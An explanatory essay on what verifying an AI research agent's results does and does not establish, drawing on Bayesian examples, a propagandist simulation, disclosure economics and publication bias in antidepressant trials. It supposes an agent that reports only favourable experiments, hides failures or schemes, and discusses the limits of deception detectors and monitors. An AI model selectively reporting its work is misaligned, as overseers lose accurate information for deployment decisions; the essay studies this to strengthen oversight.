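# Verified research results and the coverage of the questions that matter

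## What does checking a research result establish, and what does it leave open?

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers intend, and how to tell whether a particular system does. AI developers want AI systems to do a growing share of this research. Suppose a developer uses an AI research agent, a system that plans, runs and writes up experiments with little human help, and a few weeks later the agent delivers fifty results about a new model. Some are proofs about a monitoring scheme. Others are analyses of logged conversations, or experiments in which the agent trained the model in a new way and measured what changed. Independent checkers examine all fifty results, and every one passes. How much does the person who must decide whether to deploy the model now know?

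People want to automate this work mostly because researchers and time are scarce. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), worries about a period when AI systems speed up the building of stronger AI systems while safety work still depends on humans, who are slow and scarce. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), report that they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could work on alignment too. For now, people at OpenAI set the research priorities and decide what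 to deploy.

When research is handed to an agent, nobody knows how far to trust it. It might be careless, it might have learned to please whoever grades it, or it might be working against its developers. Checking its results seems to avoid these problems, because a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. Carlsmith calls this output-focused evaluation and contrasts it with process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced the output. For example, someone can judge the accuracy of a string theory textbook by reading it and trying to follow the claims, which is output-focused, or by asking about the professors' reputations and the peer review, which is process-focused. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argued in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike's later essay, *Alignment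 is not solved* (2026), suggests that a developer might cope with models that have poor research taste by letting them try many things, filtering the findings, and having them replicate the most interesting ones many times.

Carlsmith doubts that the two kinds of evaluation can be separated so cleanly. A manager's code review may catch an employee's accidental bugs but miss the ones the employee hid on purpose, so how far the manager can rely on the review depends on what the manager knows about the employee. This is a real worry about checking, but the objection examined here arises even if the checkers miss nothing and all fifty results are true.

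### Three grades of verification

From here on, verification means checking that one reported result is correct. It has three grades: going through a proof or calculation, recomputing an analysis from the same data, and rerunning a study to collect new data.

Researchers don't agree on what to call the different kinds of checks. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting the same result from the original data and code, and "replicability" for getting consistent results from new data. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, published definitions in 2016 that swap the two words, and some fields use them interchangeably. "Recomputing" a result from the original data and "rerunning" a study to collect new data are harder to confuse.

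Proofs allow the strictest checking. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument, and a pass establishes that the stated theorem follows from the axioms. A user can also print the axioms a proof depends on, which exposes any assumption the author added and any step the author skipped. But according to Lean's manual, this check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches the intended meaning and the people who wrote any imported libraries were honest. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) use the term "specification risk" for the chance that the formal statement differs from what the mathematician had in mind, and say this risk remains with the human.

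Suppose one of the agent's fifty results is a theorem that a monitor will catch every forbidden action if the model writes down its plans before it acts. Lean accepts the proof, but it can't establish whether the actual model writes down its plans, because that is an empirical fact about the model.

If a result comes with data and code, a checker can rerun the analysis on the agent's files and compare the numbers. Jon Claerbout launched a movement for sharing data and code in the 1990s because minor mistakes in code can cause serious errors in reported results. Suppose the agent reported that the model deceived users in 0.8% of ten thousand logged conversations. If the checker also gets 0.8%, this establishes that the figure comes from running that analysis on those conversations. The figure may still be a poor measure of deception, because a scoring program that counts outright lies but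 ignores half-truths will produce the same 0.8% every time it is run.

Rerunning a study takes more work and establishes more. The checker follows the original method as closely as possible but gathers new conversations or trains the model again from scratch. If the new result is consistent with the old one, allowing for the uncertainty in what the researchers are measuring, the original finding was probably not an accident of one sample. But results can agree and still be inaccurate, which the National Academies illustrate with an archery target. Three arrows can land in a tight cluster in the outer ring. Someone who doesn't know where the bull's-eye is can't conclude from the cluster that the archer is accurate, because the archer may have a steady bias. Similarly, ten thousand new conversations, scored by the program that ignores half-truths, will give something close to 0.8% again.

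A checker can go further and repeat the study in other settings, such as another language or much longer conversations. The National Academies call a result that holds in those settings "generalizable". This is the most informative check, but it is a borderline case of verification because someone has to choose the settings. A checker who tests longer conversations rather than conversations in which the model controls a bank account has started to choose research questions.

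### The right thing, built right

Engineers have long used two terms, verification and validation, to describe the recurring problem in these examples. Lecturers at UC Irvine, starting from definitions that the software engineer Barry Boehm gave in 1984, summarize verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

NASA's handbook for systems engineers gives more exact definitions. Verification is proof that a product complies with its requirements, down to each sentence that contains the word "shall". Validation is proof that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. Both can use tests, analyses, inspections and demonstrations, and NASA allows engineers to combine them in a single test to save money. Engineers verify the product against the approved list of requirements and validate it against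 the description of how people will actually use it.

One of NASA's examples shows how much the answers from verification and validation can differ. A requirement might state that a safety arming pin must carry a red flag with the words "Remove Before Flight" in black letters. An inspector can verify that by looking at the flag, but it takes validation to establish whether the flag is enough to make a tired ground crew remove the pin.

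The requirements themselves can also be flawed. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in a presentation to other systems engineers, apply verification and validation to requirements. People can verify a set of requirements by asking whether each is correct and the set is complete, and validate it by asking whether it properly represents what the customer needs.

A research result also has something like a specification, which is the claim as its author worded it. All three grades of verification compare the work with that claim. Validation would mean asking whether the claim, if true, is one that the person deciding on deployment needed. The comparison with engineering is loose in one respect, because an engineer usually validates one product against one purpose, while the fifty results have to serve a single decision together. Even if each result was worth finding out, the set could still be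 a poor basis for that decision.

The property that matters is coverage, which is how far a set of results, taken together, answers the questions a decision depends on. Coverage differs from one decision to another. The same fifty results might cover the decision to let a few hundred testers use the model but fall well short of covering the decision to let it run a hospital's computers.

### What fifty passes leave open

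The person deciding whether to deploy a system needs an overall safety assessment, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes as a judgement, built from many pieces of evidence, of how likely the system is to be safe. The four researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, want an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that individually correct results can add up to a badly wrong assessment, even when the agent that produced them is not scheming. Checking results one at a time can miss such errors in four places.

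Checking a reported result leaves open what happened in the work that never reached the checkers. A research portfolio is the whole set of studies that a field, funder or research programme carries out, reported or not. If the agent ran four hundred experiments and the checkers saw fifty, the portfolio is all four hundred. Suppose the agent tested a training method on eight versions of the model, and the method reduced cheating on one version but did nothing on the other seven. If the agent reported only the success, the seven failures would be among the experiments the checkers never saw. The reported result would still hold up when they reran the experiment, because the method does work on that version. The agent need not have meant to deceive anyone, since it may have been instructed to report whatever looked promising. The same habit contributes to publication bias in medicine and psychology.

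Now suppose instead that the agent reported all four hundred experiments. The reader still has to ask whether they addressed the questions that matter. If every experiment used conversations of a few minutes, but the developer means to let the model work unattended for days, then nobody ran the most useful experiments. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the tasks they call hard to supervise, meaning that clear criteria are missing and human judgement is systematically flawed. Steering includes judging whether individual directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. In their sketch of the early stages of automation, humans set the directions and judge how representative the experiments are. Later, agents propose directions and increasingly write the safety assessments too, and the remaining humans have roughly the role of a funding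 body reviewing the results of its grants.

A true result on a question that matters can still be worth very little. For example, the agent might find a way to reduce the model's flattery of its users from 4.0% of replies to 3.8%. With enough replies, the difference will be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and the checkers will find it again when they rerun the experiment. But a difference this small should not change anyone's decision. A result's importance is how much it matters for knowledge or action. A checker cannot judge this from the result alone, because it depends on what people already knew and what they are trying to decide. The judgement is harder when the evidence is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an experiment on a "model organism", a model that researchers have made misbehave so that they can study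 it. A human has to decide how relevant such an experiment is to whether the real model is scheming. If the human gets that wrong, every assessment that cites the experiment may be worthless, even though the experiment was sound.

The last place a gap can remain is the list of dangers from which the work began. Safety engineers call drawing up such a list hazard identification. An unstudied question and an unlisted danger need different remedies. Everyone at the company may know that the model will run unattended for days, but the company may not have paid for the experiments. More money would fix that. Increasing the funding for known questions would not address a danger that nobody has thought of. The developer could list twenty dangers, the agent could produce a sound and important study of each, and the model could still fail in a way that was not on the list.

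Verification checks a result against requirements that somebody has already written down, so it cannot add new ones to the list. At NASA, new concerns often come from separate risk analyses, and engineers then add checks to address them. For AI systems, the list may also need to grow from one model to the next because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, more capable models have more ways to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026, in discussing its own experiments with automated researchers, that some failures may be so rare or so new that no benchmark for them exists.

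Left-out results differ from the other three gaps in a way that matters for any remedy, because an auditor with full access could in principle find them. The seven failed trials were run, and their files probably exist. The choice of questions, the importance of the answers and the completeness of the list depend on decisions about what to study, and a decision not to study something leaves no failed run on a disk. Even if the auditor read every log from all four hundred experiments, they would not find an experiment that nobody thought to run.

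## How can a set of true reports support a false conclusion?

Suppose a model is either safe or unsafe, and a developer has to decide whether to deploy it. A safe model passes each test with probability 0.9, and an unsafe model with probability 0.6. Before seeing any evidence, the developer considers the two equally likely. A research agent then reports five passes, and independent checkers confirm every one. The developer still can't work out how likely the model is to be safe, because that depends on how the agent came to report those five.

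### One report, three answers

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, compares how probable the report would be if the model were safe with how probable it would be if the model were unsafe. Because the developer started with a 0.5 probability that the model was safe, the updated probability is the first of these figures divided by their sum.

Suppose the agent ran only five tests and would have reported them whatever the results. A safe model passes all five with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590, and an unsafe model with probability 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078. If all five pass, the probability that the model is safe rises to 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.078) ≈ 0.88.

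Now suppose the agent ran twenty tests, picked any five passes to report and left out the rest. The developer learns only that the model passed at least five of the twenty tests. A safe model would almost certainly do so, but so would an unsafe one, which passes twelve on average and fewer than five only about three times in ten thousand. The probability that the model is safe is 1 / (1 + 0.9997) ≈ 0.50, so the five reports, though true, give the developer essentially no evidence of safety.

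Finally, suppose the developer gets the logs and finds that the other fifteen tests failed. Each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The odds started even, so they are now 1.5⁵ × 0.25¹⁵ ≈ 0.000000007, which gives the model about a one in 140 million chance of being safe.

The logs could also have been evidence that the model is safe. A safe model passes eighteen of twenty tests on average, and if the logs had contained eighteen passes and two failures, the odds that the model is safe would be about 92 to 1, a probability of 0.99. So the same five verified passes are compatible with near-certainty that the model is safe or that it is unsafe.

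The fifteen unseen tests do no harm by themselves. If the checkers had drawn five of the twenty tests at random and all five had passed, the probability of safety would be 0.88 again, even though nobody had looked at the other fifteen. The denominator, meaning the number of attempts behind the reported results, matters when the outcomes influenced which results the reader got to see. (The arithmetic also treats the tests as independent of one another, which is generous, since safety tests can share the same flaws.)

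### Noise and settings

Rerunning the five tests that the agent picked gives the checkers new evidence only if an unsafe model's results can vary between runs. Suppose an unsafe model has an independent 60% chance of passing each test on each run. It will then pass all five again only 8% of the time, so a second set of five passes raises the developer's probability that the model is safe from 0.50 to 0.88. Suppose instead that an unsafe model always passes the same twelve tests and always fails the same eight, while a safe one always passes the same eighteen. The model will then pass the five tests however often the checkers run them, and the developer's probability stays at 0.50.

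When each test result depends on chance, the agent is selecting over noise, meaning that it picks out results that look good by luck. Suppose an agent tries 100 useless training methods and tests each at the 5% level, so that each has a 5% chance of looking effective. About five will look effective. If checkers rerun those five on fresh data, each again has a 5% chance of looking effective, and the chance that none of them does is more than three in four.

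Selection over settings is harder to deal with because the reported results are real. Suppose an agent builds a detector for deception and tries it in 60 settings, with different languages, tasks and kinds of lie. The detector works in 12 of them, and the agent reports only those 12. Checkers who rerun the 12 experiments will find that the detector works every time. But if the developer uses it in a setting drawn at random from the 60, it has a one in five chance of working. More reruns make the problem worse, because they increase the developer's confidence without testing any new settings.

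Real detectors can vary this much. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies. They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random deceptive reply above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard probe scored 0.984 on a dataset in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but 0.374 on one in which the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew. Natarajan and colleagues published all ten scores, which averaged 0.689, but a report of only the 0.984 would have been just as correct.

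The choice of datasets can determine which method looks best. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) compared thirteen forecasting methods on thirteen standard datasets, then searched for the datasets that made each method look best. With four datasets, a typical number for studies in that field, six of the thirteen methods could be presented as the best, and ten as one of the best three. With six datasets, ten could still be presented as one of the best three. Nobody would have to falsify a number or even intend to mislead, and the paper uses "cherry-picking" for accidental choices as well as deliberate ones.

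With enough datasets to choose from, a selective reporter can even reverse a comparison. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) gives an example with two common algorithms and 66 datasets, where one algorithm is better on average but a reporter can choose datasets that make the other look better. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) looks at a sample of 28 studies of feature selection, the task of finding the useful variables in a dataset, and counts from 2 to 19 datasets per study. A reader who sees only two datasets can't rule out selective reporting, though the small number doesn't show that it happened.

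### A propagandist who reports only genuine findings

So far one agent has both produced the evidence and chosen what to show. The philosophers Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, separated the two roles. They wanted to know whether tactics that the tobacco industry had used could work in principle, and they built a simulation with three kinds of participants. It runs as follows:

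1. Scientists compare two treatments. Everyone knows that the old one works half the time. The new one is in fact slightly better and works, say, 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse.
2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief in the new treatment. In every round, those who favour it try it on a fixed number of patients, while the others stick with the old one. They share results with their neighbours in a network, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule.
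3. Policymakers run no trials. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and update on the results of the scientists they listen to.
4. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and forwards to every policymaker only those trials in which the new treatment worked less than half the time. The propagandist invents nothing and has no influence on the scientists.

Weatherall and colleagues looked at the runs in which the scientists reached the truth. The policymakers ended up only slightly behind them when there was no propagandist. When there was one, the policymakers often became nearly certain that the old treatment was better, even though every scientist was more than 99% sure that the new one was.

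The propagandist relies on trials that mislead by chance, which are more common when trials are small. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, a trial with ten patients will produce fewer than five successes about 26% of the time, so twenty scientists who each run one will produce about five misleading trials per round. With 100 patients per trial, the share drops to about 13%, and with 1,000 to less than 0.1%. A larger effect also makes misleading trials less common. If the treatment works 70% of the time, only about 5% of ten-patient trials are misleading.

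Policymakers do better when they listen to more scientists. Adding scientists to the community helps less, because a policymaker who has time for only ten gains nothing from the extra ones, while the propagandist gains more trials to choose from. The propagandist also benefits from double counting, because a policymaker may hear of an unlucky trial from both the scientist who ran it and the propagandist, and treat it as two trials. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists, though the overall pattern remained. A policymaker who heard from every scientist and counted each trial once would have all the data.

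In a second version, the propagandist also runs trials and publishes only the ones that favour the old treatment. With 1,000 patients, the best strategy is to run a separate trial on each patient and publish the 450 or so in which the new treatment fails. A single trial of all 1,000 would almost certainly show that the new treatment works, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish.

A selection of true results can mislead people even when nobody intends harm. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who tries to be fair by sharing one result from each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had shared two results at random.

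The simulation supports a narrower conclusion than it might seem to, for two reasons. First, the propagandist selects only among trials whose results differ by chance. Checkers who reran the forwarded trials with many more patients would expose them, but would not expose a propagandist who chose among settings. Second, the policymakers naively apply Bayes' rule to each forwarded trial as though it had reached them by chance, which is the same mistake as answering 0.88 when the agent has picked five passes out of twenty. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might learn to allow for filtering, but leave this to future work.

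### When silence counts against the sender

Economists have studied readers who do allow for filtering. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples and may be vague about the number but may not legally lie. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, so does best to state the exact number.

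Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal them but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman holds back is bad, so the salesman ends up concealing nothing that matters. Likewise, if the developer knows that the research agent ran twenty tests and could have shown them all, the developer can infer from a report of five passes that the other fifteen tests failed, because the agent would have shown a sixth pass if it had one.

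This is a serious reply to the objection because it implies that nobody needs to force the agent to open its files. But as Milgrom points out, the result in effect assumes that the buyer, here the reader, can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown. If the developer can look at only five of the twenty tests, the agent shows five passes and the developer's estimate stays at 0.50. The developer avoids a mistake by being sceptical, but still doesn't learn what the other fifteen tests would have revealed.

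People are less sceptical than the theory requires. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students in which a sender drew lettered balls from an urn that was either red or yellow. In a red urn, 45% of the balls carried the letter A, compared with 10% in a yellow urn. The sender showed some of the balls to a receiver, who guessed the probability that the urn was red. The higher the guess, the more the sender earned.

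When the sender had drawn one ball and showed an A, receivers guessed 0.82 on average, which is almost exactly right for a ball that nobody selected. When the sender had drawn fifty balls and could show only one, receivers who saw an A still guessed 0.64 on average. But fifty draws from even a yellow urn include at least one A more than 99% of the time, so if every sender showed the best ball available, the right guess would be 0.50. Some senders with yellow urns were reluctant to show an A, so seeing one was slightly more informative than that. Guesses in this version were still about ten points too high on average, although receivers knew exactly how many balls the sender had drawn.

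Requiring senders to show a ball would have changed almost nothing, because senders with fifty balls nearly always showed one anyway. Letting them show more balls was more useful. With ten balls drawn, increasing the limit from one ball to three raised the correlation between receivers' guesses and the true colour from 0.26 to 0.62.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) shows that when noise follows a bell curve, selection can make a result more informative if the reader anticipates it. The best of many draws varies less than a single draw, so a reader who knows how strongly the sender selected can subtract the expected boost and get a more precise measurement. To know how much to subtract, the reader needs the denominator, which is the number of draws the sender chose from.

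Unravelling stops when the reader can't tell whether the sender has anything to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast, so they can't distinguish a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

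Suppose the developer again starts with a 0.5 probability that the model is safe and wonders about one further test, in which the model works unattended for days. The research agent would report a pass, but it has reported nothing. If the developer knows that the agent ran the test, they can infer from its silence that the model failed, and the probability of safety falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.20. Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that the agent ran it. The probability of silence is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 for a safe model and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 for an unsafe one, so the probability of safety falls only to 0.55 / 1.25 = 0.44. Hiding a failure now keeps the developer's estimate higher, because admitting it would have lowered the estimate to 0.20. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent ran the test, silence lowers the estimate only to 0.49.

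Milgrom mentioned but did not explore the case of a buyer who can't verify how much data the salesman has. Someone who reads an AI agent's report without access to its logs is in the same position, because they can't tell whether fifty correct results came from fifty experiments or four hundred.

### When one result is enough

A single result can still be strong evidence. If a theorem covers every case that matters to the decision, selective reporting can't hide an unfavorable one. A valid proof is equally strong evidence whether the agent found it on the first attempt or after 999 failures. However, the theorem must be universal, because proofs for only 12 of 60 settings would leave the developer no better off than the detector did. Its assumptions must also hold for the real system.

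An exhaustive enumeration covers every case on a finite list, as a universal theorem covers every case on an infinite one. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a public collection of datasets for testing classification methods, shows a worthless method clearly beating the standard one on each of twenty datasets chosen for that purpose. An outsider has essentially no way to know whether the twenty were chosen fairly, but anyone who runs the method on the whole archive can see that they were not. Similarly, a report on all 60 settings would show the detector's 48 failures alongside its 12 successes. The report would cover only those 60 settings, so the detector could still perform unexpectedly in a 61st.

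An experiment can also be so decisive that selecting among noisy results hardly matters. Suppose an unsafe model would pass a certain test only once in a million attempts, while a safe one nearly always passes. Even if the agent ran the test a hundred times and reported a single pass, an unsafe model would produce such a report at most once in 10,000 cases. A developer who initially gave the model a 50% chance of being safe could then be more than 99.9% confident that it was, without knowing how many times the agent ran the test, as long as the number was not enormous. The large trials in the simulation offer weaker protection of the same kind, since a propagandist choosing from twenty trials of 1,000 patients would have only about a 1% chance of finding even one that pointed the wrong way.

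A counterexample needs much less supporting evidence than other results to be decisive. If someone claims that a monitor catches every forbidden action, one verified miss refutes the claim, even if the agent's report omits ten thousand successful catches.

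## What happened when medicine and psychology looked for their missing results?

Doctors and psychologists were looking for missing results long before AI research agents existed. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave the problem its lasting name. His 1979 paper, *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, describes an extreme case in which none of the effects a field studies are real. Researchers who test at the 5% level will still get a significant result in 5% of their studies. If journals print only those, every published finding will be false, and the other 95% of the studies will stay in file drawers. Someone who recomputed every published analysis might still find no mistakes.

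Nobody can count all the studies that go unpublished, so Rosenthal proposed calculating how many it would take to overturn a finding. The method uses Z-scores, which measure how far a result lies from "no effect" in units of its standard error. If K published studies have an average score of Z, their combined score is K × Z / √K. Adding X unpublished studies whose scores average zero leaves the top of this fraction unchanged and turns the bottom into √(K + X). The combined result stops being significant when the fraction falls to 1.645, which happens when X = (K × Z)² / 2.706 − K. This X became known as the fail-safe number. If it was in the thousands, a reviewer could argue that so many unpublished studies were unlikely to exist.

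The mistake is assuming that the hidden scores average zero. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, works through a case with 1,000 studies of an effect that doesn't exist, where journals publish only the 50 significant ones. Those 50 have an average score of 2.06, so by the formula it would take about 3,900 hidden studies to cancel them. The 950 hidden studies are already enough. All 1,000 scores average zero, so without the 50 highest, the rest must average slightly less than zero. The published scores add up to about 103 and the hidden ones to about −103. A reviewer who trusted the fail-safe number would have judged a nonexistent effect safe from being overturned by unpublished results.

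*Publication Bias and File-drawer Problem* (2008) lists four earlier versions of Scargle's objection, published between 1978 and 1988. Scargle suspects that the number stayed in use partly because researchers calculated it mechanically, found that it supported their conclusions and saw no reason to look further. Even a correct version would show only whether the combined result stays significant, but a doctor choosing a drug needs to know how large the benefit is.

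### An archive with the failures still in it

Measuring the damage directly requires a complete list of the studies carried out. For new drugs in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application for approval, and must state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. Afterwards it must report what those planned analyses found and hand over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians use to check the results.

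For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of twelve antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the medical journals for each trial. They asked the manufacturers about any they couldn't find. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive and 24 negative. Turner and colleagues called the other twelve "questionable" because the FDA had found them neither positive nor clearly negative, for example when the drug missed its main target but beat placebo on several secondary measures.

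| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published with that verdict | Published as positive despite it | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Someone who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared successful. In the FDA's files, the success rate was 51%.

The 22 disappointing trials that were never published left a checker nothing to examine. Another 11 were published as successes. The results highlighted in those papers may well have been correct, but they weren't the ones the company had told the FDA it would use to judge the drug. Nine of the papers omitted the disappointing main result, and the other two gave it less prominence than a favourable one. Recomputing the highlighted comparison from the raw data would probably have confirmed it, so a checker would have needed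 the original plan to see the problem.

Authors can also change the message more mildly, by reporting the main result correctly but describing it too favourably. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* adds 31 newer trials to Turner's 74. Of the 52 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, 25 appeared in journals. Ten of those looked positive there because the authors had omitted or swapped outcomes. Another five were reported with their negative results, but their abstracts had a favourable spin, such as a conclusion that the treatment was effective. A busy doctor would therefore have recognised ten of the 52 as disappointing.

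Turner and colleagues measured how much this inflated the drugs' apparent benefit. They divided the difference between drug and placebo by the standard deviation, which gives a scale on which 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journal articles, about a third higher. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. The FDA's figures for the published trials alone averaged 0.37, so the missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the inflation, and the way the articles reported the published trials accounts for roughly 0.04.

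When Turner and colleagues pooled all the trials of each of the twelve drugs, every drug still beat placebo. The journals had misled doctors only about how well the drugs worked. That can still change a decision, because a doctor has to weigh a drug's benefit against its side effects.

The FDA's files don't show whether companies held papers back or journals turned them down. Evidence from the social sciences points mainly to the researchers. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed experiments that had gone through a shared American survey programme, so they too had a list of studies that didn't depend on the results. Null results (those with no statistically significant effect) were less likely to be published, largely because the researchers never wrote them up, as Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) recount in *It must be very hard to publish null results*. Researchers who expect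 a rejection may not bother to submit, so journals can cause results to go unpublished without rejecting them.

Reporting of antidepressant trials has improved since. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 30 trials, 15 were positive, and all of those were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were published as negative, six were not published, and two were published only in a joint article. Neither of those two had found a significant benefit, and pooling them under the planned analysis would not have produced one. The joint article used a different method to account for patients who dropped out, and led with a significant combined result.

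By this count, the share of negative trials that companies reported transparently rose from 11% to 47%, and the inflation of the effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The sample is small, though, and decisions within one company are unlikely to be independent, so a different set of companies might have produced a different trend. Five of the six missing trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, while every trial of the two newest drugs was published accurately.

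### Inferring the missing studies from the published ones

Most fields have nothing like the FDA's archive, so people who combine studies try to infer the missing results from the published ones. The best-known tool is the funnel plot, a chart of each study's effect against its precision. Small studies give more scattered results than large ones, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel, narrow where the large studies lie and wide where the small ones do. If researchers have left small studies with disappointing results unpublished, one corner of the funnel's wide end will be empty.

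An empty corner can have causes other than publication bias. Small trials might, for instance, enrol sicker patients who benefit more. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes methods for reviewing medical evidence, warns reviewers not to equate an asymmetrical funnel plot with publication bias. A symmetrical plot doesn't rule out publication bias either. Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, drew the plots for Turner's twelve drugs using only the published trials. They saw no asymmetry for any of the drugs, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing. A likely reason is that funnel plots are good at revealing missing small studies, and the missing trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153.

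Trinquart and colleagues then tried two statistical corrections and compared the results with the FDA's data. The first fits a line through the published results and extends it to an imaginary trial of infinite precision. The second, a selection model, assumes that less precise trials are less likely to be published and gives extra weight to those that were. Averaged over the twelve drugs, the effect was 0.42 in the published trials and 0.31 in the full FDA data. The fitted line cut the estimate to 0.16, about half the FDA figure. For fluoxetine (Prozac), which had no unpublished trials, it cut the estimate from 0.27 to almost zero.

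The selection model did much better, with an average of 0.34. But Trinquart and colleagues had to give it rough guesses about how likely precise and imprecise trials were to be published, and without the FDA's archive, no one could have told which correction to believe. Scargle considers the true relation between a study's result and its chance of publication unknowable, because it depends on so many human decisions.

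A newer method, p-curve, uses only significant results, so it doesn't require guesses about unpublished studies. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. If there is no effect, the p-values below 0.05 should be spread evenly, with as many between 0.04 and 0.05 as between 0 and 0.01. If there is an effect, very small p-values should be the most common. A concentration near zero therefore suggests that selective reporting can't fully explain a set of findings.

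Statisticians disagree about whether p-curve is sound. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, advise researchers to stop using it. They object that strengthening a study's result can weaken the overall verdict, because a study that just reaches significance joins the set with a p-value near 0.05. They also object that people commonly read a favourable verdict as applying to the whole set, when it supports only the claim that at least one of the studies found a real effect. Of the roughly 270 p-curve analyses they reviewed, 84% were favourable.

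In *P-curve works in practice*, Simonsohn (2025), one of p-curve's inventors, accepts that the method has these statistical flaws but argues that they rarely matter. When he simulated sets of studies and made every p-value slightly lower, p-curve's verdict became weaker in less than 3% of cases. He also asks what critics would use instead, since abandoning p-curve and assuming that nobody reports selectively would hardly be better.

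Even if Simonsohn is right, p-curve would be of limited use for judging coverage. It tests whether luck and selection could have produced the results. The deception detector that worked in 12 of 60 settings would pass easily, because its 12 successes were real and their p-values contain no information about the 48 failures.

Psychologists have also compared published findings with new, much larger experiments that many laboratories run together from a fixed plan. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) did this for fifteen psychological effects and found that the average effect in the earlier literature was about three times as large as in the new experiments. None of the statistical corrections they tried closed the gap. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, show that unpublished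 results probably don't explain the whole gap. They removed every significant result in the expected direction, as though each had been published only because of bias, and averaged the rest. For 62% of the effects they could test this way, the average was still larger than in the new experiments.

That test assumes that publication depends only on whether a result is significant, not on its size. If that is roughly right, selective publication can't be the full explanation. Lewis and colleagues suggest that researchers who know an effect well tailor their materials to their participants, while the joint experiments use the same materials everywhere. So even an excellent replication can't establish how much of a literature is missing.

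### Announcing a trial before it starts

Because unpublished results are so hard to infer, reformers in medicine have tried to get researchers to declare each trial before anyone knows how it will turn out. The researchers enter the treatment, the kind of patients, the planned number of participants and the primary outcome in a public registry. The primary outcome is the main measure they will use to judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year. The registry dates the entry and records later changes.

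Registration helps in two ways. First, a missing result is a much worse sign if the reader knows that the study took place, as with the test of the unattended model. A registry gives readers of medical research something close to that knowledge, and a log that an AI agent can't edit might do the same for its experiments. Second, a reader can compare the published paper with the plan, which would have exposed the eleven antidepressant trials whose message changed.

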